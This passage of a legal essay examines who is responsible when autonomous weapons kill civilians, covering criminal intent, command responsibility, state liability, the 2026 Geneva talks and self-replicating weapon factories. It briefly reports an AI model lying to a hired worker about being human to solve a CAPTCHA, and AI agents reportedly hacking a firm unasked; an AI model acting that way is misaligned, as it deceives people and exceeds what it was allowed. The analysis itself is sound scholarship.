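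The most disputed case is the officer who knows only of a risk. Suppose tests have shown that the drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one on one flight in ten, and the officer sends it anyway. Lawyers in countries such as the United States and Britain would call this recklessness if the risk was unjustified. Many other European systems use a related concept, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees a harmful result and accepts it.

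ICC judges at first disagreed about *dolus eventualis*. One pre-trial chamber accepted it in 2007 in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a militia leader whom the Court later convicted of using child soldiers, but another rejected it in 2009 in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former vice-president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2014 the Appeals Chamber required "virtual certainty" in Lubanga's case, and a one-in-ten risk is far below that.

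The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter with defendants. In cases including that of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, it held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The Red Cross reads the First Additional Protocol the same way. Bo and colleagues report that many scholars think Article 30 generally excludes recklessness, but others still debate whether the word "intentionally" in Article 8 sets a separate standard. The ICC would therefore probably acquit the officer, but a national court that followed the Yugoslavia tribunal could convict.

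Prosecutors might have a better case if the officer approved many flights. With a one-in-ten error rate, 50 flights have about a 99.5% chance of at least one attack on a civilian vehicle, by the same calculation as for the hundred launches of a sealed weapon. Prosecutors could argue that the officer knew this would happen in the ordinary course of events. But an air force that flies thousands of careful missions can be just as certain that one will go wrong, and nobody thinks that makes every air commander a war criminal. Judges would probably want evidence about particular flights, such as reports of earlier mistakes on the same road.

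An officer who should have known about the risk but never opened the test report lacks the intent and knowledge that Article 30 requires. Some countries punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others leave such cases to military discipline. Even negligence may be hard to prove, because people tend to trust automated systems and an opaque design can hide the danger. If nobody could have foreseen the error, there is no crime under any of these standards.

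Experts also disagree about what the officer needed to know. Some lawyers think users must understand how the weapon reaches its results. Experts whom Bo and colleagues consulted thought users need to know its effects in the particular attack. The second view seems more reasonable, just as a Harpy's operator does not need to read its source code. Bo and colleagues add that users may normally assume the people who tested the weapon acted in good faith.

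If the crew kept its data link, watched the drone turn towards the minibus and did nothing, prosecutors would also have to show that failing to stop an attack counts as committing one. The delegates who drafted the Rome Statute considered a general rule on such omissions but could not agree on it. A crew with no link could not have intervened, so the case against them would have to rest on the decision to launch.

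### Command responsibility needs a human crime

Article 28 seems better suited to a careless superior, but it applies only if a subordinate commits a crime, and a drone can't commit one. It covers a military commander who had effective control over subordinates, "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that they were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crimes.

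Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which the organisation wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic, treats the weapon as the commander's subordinate and identifies four obstacles:

- A machine has no criminal intent, so it commits no crime for which the commander could be responsible.
- A commander may have no warning of what the machine is about to do.
- Nobody can meaningfully punish a machine, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it.
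- A commander may lack effective control, for example because communications have failed.

If the prosecution treats the weapon as the subordinate, it fails because there is no criminal intent. But the subordinate can be a person. Suppose a captain deliberately sends the Kargu-2 to kill refugees, and a colonel who should have known does nothing. The captain has committed a crime, and the colonel can be responsible for failing to prevent it, just as if the captain had used a rifle. Bo and colleagues describe this relationship between humans as the traditional one, and point out that treating weapons as subordinates conflicts with a UN principle that accountability cannot pass to machines.

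This leaves out the situation that worries Human Rights Watch most, in which the captain was only careless. The captain then probably committed no crime under the Rome Statute, and without a crime by the captain, the colonel is not guilty under Article 28 either, however careless the colonel was.

Even when a human subordinate has committed a crime, it can be hard to prove what the commander should have known. Human Rights Watch applies a test from earlier tribunals that requires the commander to have first received alarming information. It asks whether one robot's unlawful act would be a warning about every robot of the same model. If drones run the same software, an unlawful act by one usually should be a warning about the others. The Rome Statute's words "should have known" may also require commanders to look for information before anything alarming happens. Bo and colleagues report that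 some lawyers would call a commander negligent for not installing an available update that made the weapon more accurate.

The Bemba case shows how difficult it is to convict a commander even when the troops are human. The ICC convicted him in 2016 for murders, rapes and pillaging by his troops in the Central African Republic. Its Appeals Chamber acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had misjudged what a commander in another country could have done to stop the crimes.

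### The engineers

An engineer at STM who trained the image-recognition software may have influenced the choice of the minibus more than the officer did. Much of that work would have taken place before the war. An act is a war crime only if it is linked to an armed conflict, and Bo and colleagues expect this link to be hard to show for work finished before the fighting began. The link would be easier to show for an engineer who updated the software for use in Libya during the offensive.

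The second difficulty is that Article 25(3)(c) requires people who assist a crime to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who wanted to sell a good product does not meet this test, and might not meet it even after learning that a customer was attacking civilians. Article 25(3)(d) may cover more cases, because it includes people who contribute to a group's crime knowing what the group intends. The ICC convicted Katanga under this provision, in part for helping to supply the attackers with weapons.

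Outside the Rome Statute, courts have convicted suppliers who knew their products were being used for crimes. In 1946 a British military court sentenced the owner of a German pesticide firm and his deputy to death for supplying poison gas to concentration camps when they knew the camps used it to kill people. The court acquitted the firm's gassing technician, who had no influence over the sales. That distinction would also matter in a weapons company, where a programmer may know about a danger but have no say over who buys the product.

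All these routes require somebody to have committed the main crime. If the officer in Libya lacked the necessary intent, the engineer did not assist a war crime. The exception is an engineer who secretly programs a weapon to attack buses, who could commit the crime through the innocent soldiers who launch it. Prosecutors would still have to show that the crime was linked to the conflict.

In a 2024 book chapter, *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Marta Bo argues that programmers' control begins during development and continues while the weapon is in use. She would trace responsibility to those who could understand and foresee the risk of a crime. This is a good account of which engineers to investigate, but the ICC's requirement of purpose would still apply, so an engineer who foresaw the risk and ignored it might escape conviction there.

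### The states behind the weapon

States are easier to hold responsible because nobody has to prove that an individual had a guilty mind. The officer belonged to Libya's government forces, so Libya would be responsible if the attack broke the laws of war. Human Rights Watch accepts that lawyers could assign responsibility to the state using the weapon "relatively easily".

But an attack that kills civilians does not always break the law. If the army took every feasible precaution and the software failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, Libya may have broken no rule. Bo and colleagues consider it unsettled which unintended harms count as violations.

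Turkey's responsibility would depend on its part in the attack. If Turkish soldiers had launched the drone under Turkish command, their conduct would count as Turkey's own. If Turkey only supplied the drone, it could be responsible for knowingly helping Libya break the law. Lawyers disagree about whether a supplier must also have intended the violation. On a broad reading of the Geneva Conventions, Turkey also had a duty to take care that the forces it armed obeyed the laws of war.

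The Panel listed the Kargu-2's transfer to Libya as a violation of the arms embargo and named Turkey as responsible. It also found that Turkey had repeatedly failed to cooperate with its enquiries. The Panel could find a state responsible for a violation, but it could not punish anyone, and it called the embargo "totally ineffective".

The family's relatives would have little chance of success if they sued. International law generally protects states from lawsuits in other countries' courts. Suing the manufacturer can be just as hard. Human Rights Watch gives the example of the United States, where the military is immune from claims over combat and acts abroad, and contractors are largely immune if they followed the government's specifications. Even if the manufacturer had no immunity, the relatives would need experts to show that the software was defective.

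### Paying for harm without proving a crime

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a way around these problems in *War Torts* (2016). A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation even if no one is convicted of a crime. Crootof argues that autonomous weapons may destroy a village or shoot down an airliner without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She would make states pay for such serious violations of the laws of war, much as many legal systems make companies pay for accidents in dangerous industries.

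In a later article of the same title, from 2022, she extends the idea beyond autonomous weapons, and states would have to pay for civilian harm even when the attack was lawful. This would help the relatives in Libya considerably. They would need to prove that the government's drone killed their family, but not what the officer knew or why the software failed.

It could also encourage states to buy safer weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has to pay $2 million for each wrongful strike and that 2% of launches go wrong. Each launch would then cost the state an average of $40,000 in payments, and a sensor that halved the error rate would save it $20,000 per launch. A rich state might still decide to pay and carry on. States would also first have to agree to the scheme and to some body that could hear claims.

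Human Rights Watch rejects no-fault compensation as a substitute for accountability because it neither punishes anyone nor declares that a particular person did wrong. That criticism is fair if compensation replaces prosecution, but Crootof presents it as an addition, so the officer who wanted civilians dead could still go to prison. If an accident was nobody's fault, there is no guilty person to punish, and compensation may be the best the relatives can get.

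### How large the legal gap is

Human Rights Watch concludes that the people behind a fully autonomous weapon would usually escape liability, except when someone deliberately uses it to commit a crime, and that states should therefore ban such weapons. Ford, by contrast, argues that the existing rules are sufficient for most weapons of this kind. He also warns against judging autonomous weapons as a single class, because their legality depends on the particular system and how people use it. The cases of the four officers support his warning, since the same drone on the same road can lead to anything from a conviction to no crime at all.

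The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin argues in *The Combatant's Stance* (2016) that commanders can be guilty of war crimes they commit through a machine, whether or not the machine counts as an agent. He compares this with the trials of leaders who committed atrocities through large organisations. If a leader can be guilty of killing people through an obedient bureaucracy, the same should hold for killing them through a machine. This convincingly answers the claim that the weapon's independence protects the commander.

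But Ohlin shares part of Human Rights Watch's concern. He expects many commanders to act recklessly, without intending to kill civilians or knowing that civilians will die, and he thinks international criminal law deals poorly with recklessness. Bo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They regard the dispute about recklessness as much older than autonomous weapons, and urge states to settle what knowledge and care the law requires from each person involved.

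The gap therefore seems real but smaller than Human Rights Watch suggests, and it also exists for other weapons. An artillery officer who fires into a town while aware of an unjustified risk to civilians could escape conviction at the ICC for the same reason. Autonomous weapons may make such cases more common, because their users often know the general risk without knowing what the weapon will hit. A ban on autonomous weapons would prevent the cases that involve them, but the artillery officer could still escape conviction.

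Ohlin would create a separate crime of recklessly committing an international crime. It would cover an officer who knew about the one-in-ten error rate and sent the drone out without a good enough reason. Even then, an officer who never opened the test report could be punished only through military discipline or a national law against negligence.

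## The Geneva negotiations of 2026: what states say about human responsibility

Besides changing criminal law, governments can agree on what people must do before they use an autonomous weapon. They have discussed this in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine. Separate protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and many states want to add one on autonomous weapons.

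The parties decide by consensus, so a single formal objection blocks a proposal. Human Rights Watch (2026) complained before the November conference that some states had been "weaponizing" this rule to prevent progress. But the rule also means that the countries that build these weapons have accepted any text that passes.

### The guiding principles of 2019

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding. One states that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for accountability for developing, deploying and using these weapons, including by operating them "within a responsible chain of human command and control". A third is that policymakers should not think of the weapons as people.

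Even if accountability cannot pass to a machine, there is reason to insist that humans keep responsibility. An army could organise an attack so badly that no officer had the job of approving it, and then there might be nobody to answer for a death. The principle therefore makes most sense as an instruction to states to make sure that somebody has that job.

### What the September text requires

The expert group's report of 4 September 2026 is more specific. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described it a week later at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report requires "control and human judgement" so that the use of these weapons complies with the law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. It also requires that people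 can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. Other provisions deal with responsibility and accountability.

The drafts show what states had in mind. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists four measures from the July draft:

- A responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack would be lawful and ethical.
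- Limits on the type of target, time, area, scale and number of engagements.
- An assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters.
- A way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, notes in its statement *Box V* (2026) that the March draft also repeated the principle that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

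Delegates spent much of the last week on what "control" should mean. Singapore argued that in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, a person could not meaningfully intervene in time, so a requirement to be able to do so throughout the operation would be impossible to meet. Israel objected to the older phrase "human judgement and control" because it might suggest continuous supervision. It said people can also exercise judgement when they design a system, plan a mission or activate a weapon. Both statements appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript.

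The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the same meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. This is a sensible standard for a fire-and-forget weapon, whose user may control its effects by choosing where to launch it.

The final text is weaker than the drafts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. The group removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether weapons are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed many of the changes at the last minute.

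States also disagree about how much the remaining text requires of them. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Turkey accepted the word "must" only as a reminder of duties that each state already had. It added that control and human judgement did not create new legal standards.

### Whether a non-configurable weapon could comply

The measures in the July draft mostly assume that people can set limits on a weapon. The table shows how they would apply to a fire-and-forget weapon with no settings and no data link.

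| Measure | What the people using the weapon could do |
|---|---|
| Chain of command | Appoint someone to assess and authorise the launch, as for any weapon |
| Limit the type of target | Launch it only where nothing else matches its target profile |
| Limit the area | Choose the launch point and direction |
| Limit the duration | Nothing, because it searches until a built-in timer or its fuel runs out |
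| Limit the scale and number of engagements | Decide how many weapons to launch |
| Let only a human change the parameters | Nothing, but no machine can change them either |
| Deactivate it | Nothing after launch |

Whether this is enough depends partly on whether the measures are compulsory. The ICRC argued that they all are, though their details vary from case to case. It pointed out that the draft required users only to be able to set limits and deactivate the weapon, not always to do so. The weapon in the table fails on the ICRC's reading. A Harpy without a data link would probably fail too, because nobody could deactivate it. Canada replied that the measures depend on the context and are not cumulative obligations, which could allow both weapons.

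It also matters whether limits set at the factory count. Suppose a munition attacks only objects shaped like tanks, searches five square kilometres and shuts down after ten minutes. If its user knows these limits and launches it over desert where only enemy tanks are moving, people have limited its effects as tightly as they could with many configurable weapons. Israel's view that people can exercise judgement through design would support accepting such a weapon.

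The adopted text therefore probably allows some non-configurable weapons, if their makers built in narrow limits and their users know those limits. A weapon that searches for nine hours over farms and villages would be much harder to defend. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a prohibition in the July draft on using autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report still restricts systems that cannot comply with the law.

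### Weapons that machines design or activate

None of these provisions deals specifically with weapons that other machines design or activate. The definition would still cover them, because it depends on what a weapon can do. The chair put on record that the purpose a weapon was designed for makes no difference.

The final text has few rules on making weapons. An earlier draft had a paragraph on manufacturing, but the chair deleted it on 3 September. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. He suggested that the paragraph could return in later negotiations. The final text also lost its references to design and development, so a state could probably let machines design a weapon without going against the text. The state would still have to carry out whatever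 legal review its existing obligations require.

The text covers activation in more detail. If one machine launched another and no person had made any judgement about the attack, the state would not have met the requirement for human judgement. The case is harder if a commander authorises a machine to launch others in a certain area for a month. Turkey put on record that weapons may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, and gave self-protection and navigation as examples. A state could try to stretch Turkey's position to cover the launches by arguing that the commander exercised judgement at the start of the month.

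Bangladesh had objected to wording under which people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", because human involvement might become "merely remote or procedural". That is a fair concern about the month-long order, since the commander could not know what would be in the area on the twentieth day. It is hard to see how one decision could count as a judgement about each attack.

### The November conference

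The parties met again from 16 to 20 November for a review conference, which they hold every five years. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. Early on 21 November, the conference instead gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. According to Anews, the group's advice on the instrument's legal status is due in 2028, and a binding protocol is one of the options.

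Anews reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The outcome fell short of the binding treaty the UN Secretary-General had wanted by the end of 2026.

Support for a treaty had been growing. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention that were ready to negotiate in August. By early September there were 70, a majority of the 128 parties. More than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference, according to the coalition. In a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. But backing a resolution commits a state to very little, and under the consensus rule a majority cannot start negotiations without the others.

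Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war causes. It accepts that human control matters, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. This would let a state call almost any arrangement human control, so it offers little protection to anyone outside that state.

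The United States has also opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Its diplomats have long argued that autonomous functions can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, they questioned whether the concern should be a type of weapon or how people use it. Their example was a missile that can recognise tanks, which counts as semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a particular tank, but could count as autonomous if the operator sends it to circle an area and pick one. This is a good argument against judging a weapon by its hardware alone, but not against binding limits on use, such as a maximum search area.

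The United States has also been wary of the word "control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states at the March session pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The American delegation reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. Good faith describes a person's attitude, so an officer could act in good faith without knowing much about the weapon or being able to influence what it does.

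Austria, which wants a treaty, argued that without one, countries would interpret the existing law in many different ways. It warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve anything. China and Britain, which did not call for a treaty, welcomed the September report and asked for a new mandate that everyone could accept.

The ICRC wants a treaty with two rules that the September draft lacked. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians, or wounded or surrendering soldiers, at significant risk. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them. The other rule would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries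 troops, but it might be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon strikes.

Both rules would work well for non-configurable weapons, because the makers could build the rules into the target profile. But the second rule would still not protect people near a tank or a radar.

### American policy on autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 shows how a military can assign responsibility without a treaty. The department first issued it in 2012, and the current version dates from January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People must make the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they don't have to control it manually. The appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation.

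Unlike the September text, the directive names the officials who must approve a weapon. For autonomous weapons that need extra review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve before formal development begins. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, together with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need, but the department must then notify Congress.

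The directive also requires realistic testing. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and must stop or request more human input if it cannot. Developers must test the weapon again if machine learning or anything else changes how it operates.

A non-configurable weapon could meet these requirements if its built-in limits matched what the commander intended. If the commander wanted a one-hour search and the weapon always searched for nine hours, the commander would have to choose a different weapon or a different plan to comply. The directive does not cover mines.

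The directive does not seem to rule out a weapon merely because other machines designed or made it. But if the weapon needed the extra review, people would still have to make the decisions: senior officials would have to approve its development and fielding, or the deputy secretary would have to waive the reviews. Sari (2026) also points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so another machine could not fill that role. However, officials approve a type of weapon, not each copy, so after approval the reviews alone would not prevent an automated factory from producing thousands more.

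The directive is only departmental policy, and the Pentagon can change it. It gives people in other countries no right to an explanation if an approved weapon kills their relatives.

### Having to answer and deserving blame

Panama's delegate argued that the text must keep human control because states need to determine who is legally responsible for violations of the law involving autonomous weapons. A chain of command can show who must account for an attack, but not that this person deserves blame.

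Suppose a colonel who has read the test reports launches a non-configurable weapon over an empty valley, and a flaw that an engineer concealed sends it into a farmhouse. The colonel must explain the decision but may have done nothing wrong. The engineer deserves much of the blame, but the September text barely covers engineers because it no longer mentions design and development. The engineer or the manufacturer might still be accountable under national law or the contract.

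The deleted references to predictability and traceability could have helped here, whereas repeating that accountability cannot pass to machines does not. The colonel can better anticipate what a predictable weapon will do, and good records make it easier to find out what the engineer knew.

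## The automatic factory: a human start button, and machines that start other machines

A colonel who launches a sealed weapon makes at least one decision about that weapon, but someone who starts an automatic factory may know nothing about any particular thing it makes. In 2025 Calderonio, who writes about law and artificial intelligence, used the example of such a factory to argue that machines never act on their own account, so responsibility for what they do begins with the person who switches them on.

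### One button, two cars

Calderonio's factory makes cars without human help, except that a person must press a start button to begin each production cycle. The robots then work until they finish the car or fail. In the first version of the story, they assemble the parts, paint the body, install the electronics and test the car as planned. Calderonio finds it reasonable to hold the woman who pressed the button responsible for this car, because the robots did what she started them to do.

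In the second version, a part is missing, and the robots change the design and make a substitute out of other parts instead of stopping. The car works but differs significantly from the blueprint, and the woman could neither foresee nor control the change. Calderonio accepts that it may be too much to hold her fully responsible if the altered car harms someone, but he also doesn't think the robots decided anything.

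Calderonio's reason is that a program cannot start until someone gives it a purpose, and cannot refuse once started. A worker who finds a part missing can choose to stop, but the robots can only continue towards the goal they already have. He therefore treats their improvisation as carrying out the woman's instruction. In his view, hers is the last relevant will behind whatever the factory makes.

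Calderonio developed the argument to explain a 2023 test of the language model GPT-4. The testers gave it one of the puzzles that websites use to keep software out, and it asked a hired worker to solve the puzzle. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. The testers had given it hints, but nobody had told it to lie. Calderonio calls the instruction to solve the puzzle a human action, and the lie a step the program found to carry it out.

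A car factory is a poor model of software that can do many things, so Calderonio also imagines a factory that can make any object. Someone still has to press the button and choose the object. Pointing to that person is a good answer if each press produces one object. It is a weaker answer if someone tells the factory to supply the country with whatever it needs for the next ten years, because that purpose is too broad to explain why the factory made one thing rather than another.

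Calderonio extends the argument to autonomous weapons. He argues that whoever activates one supplies the last relevant will behind its attack, even though the weapon selects the target. He concedes that this narrows the responsibility gap but may not close it.

### Starting something and being to blame for it

The harm would not have happened if the woman had not pressed the button. It also would not have happened without the electrician who wired the button, or without the woman's parents. Lawyers call this the "but for" test and use it only as a first step. They still have to ask whether a person who meets it should have foreseen the harm and taken more care.

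Being the last person in the chain doesn't establish blame either. Suppose the factory's owner decides what it will make and pays a trainee to press the start button each morning. The trainee's will is the last one involved, but the factory makes what the owner chose. The trainee is much like the person Horowitz and Scharre imagined pressing a button whenever a light came on. Calderonio's argument works only if the same person sets the purpose and starts the machine, and in an army different people often do these things.

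Blame depends more on what the person who starts the factory knows than on the order of events. Suppose the robots improvise a brake and the car kills a pedestrian. If the woman who pressed the start button had read that improvised brakes failed the month before, and she didn't check the parts store, she deserves blame. If she instead had a written assurance from the engineers that the robots stop whenever a part is missing, she doesn't deserve blame, even though she still helped cause the death. The engineers may, if their assurance was careless.

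Calderonio is probably right that the robots can't be to blame, but that doesn't make anyone else guilty. If a skier sets off an avalanche on a slope that the rescue service had tested and declared safe, the skier isn't to blame, even though the snow can't be either.

The argument does establish where to start looking for responsibility. Someone gave the machinery a purpose and chose to start it, and we can ask what that person knew about how it might pursue that purpose. The answer becomes less informative as machines make more of the decisions between the button press and the death.

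### Handing over the weapon in four stages

Suppose a defence ministry owns a factory that makes small flying munitions. A senior official, the founder, has it built and starts it with the general aim of supplying weapons that destroy enemy supply trucks. One of the munitions mistakes an ambulance for a truck and kills its crew. At each stage in the table, machines take over one more decision and keep those they already had.

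| What machines do | Who still helped to cause the deaths | Who must answer for them | Who could deserve blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the weapon | The founder, reviewers, factory workers, commander and operator | The state, the officials who approved the design, and the commander | Anyone who approved or used the design and should have known that it confused ambulances with trucks |
| Also build it | The founder, reviewers, commander and operator | The same, and whoever runs the factory for the ministry | Also anyone who let the factory change parts without new tests |
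| Also configure it | The same | The same | Also anyone who let a machine choose the settings without checks, or who launched the weapon without knowing enough about it |
| Also decide to launch it | The founder, reviewers, and whoever connected the factory to the launchers and left it running | The state, and an individual only if a rule or role names one | The same people, if the risk was unjustified and they knew or should have known about it |

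Automating the design changes less than one might expect, because reviewers can test a machine's design the same way as an engineer's, by flying it over trucks and ambulances and counting the mistakes. Investigating the deaths afterward would be harder, though. With a human designer, investigators can look for an engineer who knew about the flaw and kept quiet, but if a machine produced the design, perhaps no one ever understood why it treats a tall vehicle with a flat roof as a truck.

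The missing part Calderonio describes becomes dangerous once machines also build the weapon. Suppose the approved design used a heat sensor and a camera together, but the factory ran out of heat sensors and fitted a second camera instead. The finished weapon would no longer be the one people tested. The manager who allowed substitutions to save time could be to blame, but perhaps nobody is if the factory had orders to stop and a hidden fault kept it running.

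When a machine also enters the settings, the operator can only launch or refuse, like the user of a Harpy with nothing to configure. But the Harpy's makers chose its fixed limits and could explain them to a user, whereas no person has thought about the settings the machine entered. The operator may still be able to read them, and would deserve blame for launching the weapon if the screen showed a search area that included the road to a hospital.

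Even an operator who knows very little makes a decision about a specific weapon, place and time by saying yes or no. At the fourth stage, a machine detects what it classifies as trucks and launches, so that last specific human decision is gone. The only human decisions left are general ones, such as to build the factory, give it an aim, connect it to the launchers and leave it running.

Those decisions may be months old by the time the ambulance crew dies. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, call this a gap of "temporal displacement", in which the delay between authorisation and attack lets a commander deny knowing what the system would do. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people working with swarms of machines, describes an "active responsibility gap" that arises before any harm is done, when no human is aware, capable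 or motivated enough to prevent it. An operator who notices the ambulance can hold back in the first three stages, but in the fourth it may be nobody's job to look for one.

The stages need not be automated in this order. An army could let a machine launch munitions that people designed, built and configured, and again no person would decide on the particular attack. Those people would at least know how the weapon behaves, so they could judge much better whether to let a machine launch it. Automating design and manufacture mainly reduces what people know about the weapon, and automating the launch removes their last chance to intervene. Both happen in the ambulance case at the fourth stage.

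The state is still responsible for what its armed forces do, and Malik and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter who or what carried out the attack. It is much harder to hold a state responsible for what a militia does with such a factory. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state is not responsible for an armed group's acts merely because it financed and equipped the group, chose its targets and planned its operations.

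Companies may also be held responsible. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 because its AI agents had hacked another firm without being asked to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claim.

### Ten generations of successors

At the fourth stage, the founder still started the factory that made the weapon. That connection becomes remote when machines build machines. Suppose the first factory designs and starts a second, which designs and starts a third, and so on. The founder's one safety limit is that no weapon may search within two kilometres of a town.

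If each generation has a 95% chance of keeping this limit, independently of the others, and no later generation restores it once it is lost, the chance that it survives ten generations is 0.95^10, or about 60%. This chance falls below one half at the fourteenth generation.

The table also shows what would happen if people compared every new factory with the founder's original instructions and corrected nine out of ten losses of the limit. Each generation would then have a 99.5% chance of keeping it.

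| Generations | Chance that the limit survives without checks | Chance with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 77% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% |
| 14 | 49% | 93% |
| 20 | 36% | 90% |

If every factory starts two others instead of one, the tenth generation has 1,024 factories, and on average about 411 of them lack the limit. At least one descendant has then almost certainly lost it.

These figures are invented, and as with the hundred launches, the failures may not be independent. If each generation copied its checking software from the one before, a single flaw could defeat every check. The factories might also get better at preserving the limit. A real founder probably wouldn't know the figure, because people can test the first generation before starting it, but not the tenth, which doesn't exist yet.

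The founder in the example can still foresee that some descendant may break the limit, but not which one or how. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible when such a system directly causes a harm that nobody foresaw. The founder's case only partly fits this question, because the general danger was foreseeable even though the particular deaths were not.

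Negligence law offers an argument for blaming the founder. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that a person can be liable for a kind of harm they should have foreseen, even if they couldn't have foreseen exactly how it would happen. The paper concludes that people who deploy an AI agent can't use its unpredictability as an excuse, because unpredictability is part of the risk they should have foreseen.

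A 1963 British case they cite shows how the rule works. Workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. While two boys were exploring it, one of the lamps fell in and caused an explosion that severely burned one of them. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords decided that burns from an unguarded lamp were foreseeable and that this was enough for liability.

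The founder's case looks even clearer in one respect, because the two-kilometre limit was meant to prevent deaths near towns, so the founder cannot claim never to have thought of them. The founder could also have taken simple precautions. Ending the chain after three generations would have kept the chance of losing the limit to about 14%, and checking each new factory would have kept it to about 5% even after ten generations. Blycha and colleagues add that courts weigh the burden of a precaution against how serious the harm could be. A few inspections are a small burden compared with an attack on a town.

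However, a person can owe compensation without deserving blame, and criminal courts require more. In the case of the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić, which Malik and colleagues discuss, the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal wrote that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". Malik and colleagues also warn that a system acting at machine speed may cause harm before a commander has any warning. But the Blaškić judges accepted that a person who orders an act can be guilty if they know a crime is substantially likely to follow. A 40% chance of losing the limit might meet that standard if losing it were nearly certain to lead to a crime, though the founder never ordered an attack.

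The passage of time also reduces the founder's blame, but only somewhat. A soldier who mines a farmers' path is still to blame ten years later. By the tenth generation, however, other officials may have inherited the programme, seen what the factories were making, and had a better chance to stop them. Those officials would then share the blame or deserve most of it. If a descendant did something wholly different, such as cutting off a hospital's electricity, the founder's fear of searches near towns would be little evidence that the founder had foreseen it.

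On balance, a founder who knew the 95% figure and started an unchecked chain of weapon factories would deserve blame for the resulting deaths. Not knowing which factory would fail would not excuse the founder, just as an official who approves a hundred launches is not excused by not knowing which will go wrong. A founder whose tenth generation kept the limit by luck would have been just as reckless, even though nobody died.

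The judgement changes if the founder was careful. Suppose thorough tests suggested that each generation had a 99.99% chance of keeping the limit. The chance of losing it within ten generations would be only about 0.1%, and the founder might have had good reason to accept that risk. If a descendant then attacked a town because of a flaw that nobody could have found, and no official had a later chance to intervene, there could be a real responsibility gap. Sparrow's argument that a learning machine can leave nobody to blame is more persuasive here than for his aircraft, because no commander sent the machine that killed.

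### Naming a person for every activation

The most direct remedy is to require a named person to approve each activation. A weapon approved this way by definition no longer counts as a machine-built machine, so such a law would prevent the problem if it worked.

A human start button would only work if the person had time to check each weapon. If the factories activate 1,000 weapons a day and a proper check takes ten minutes, the checks take about 167 hours a day, enough work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If an army appoints one officer instead, that officer will have to approve most of the weapons without a proper check. The officer may then become what *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, following Elish, calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for failures they had little control over.

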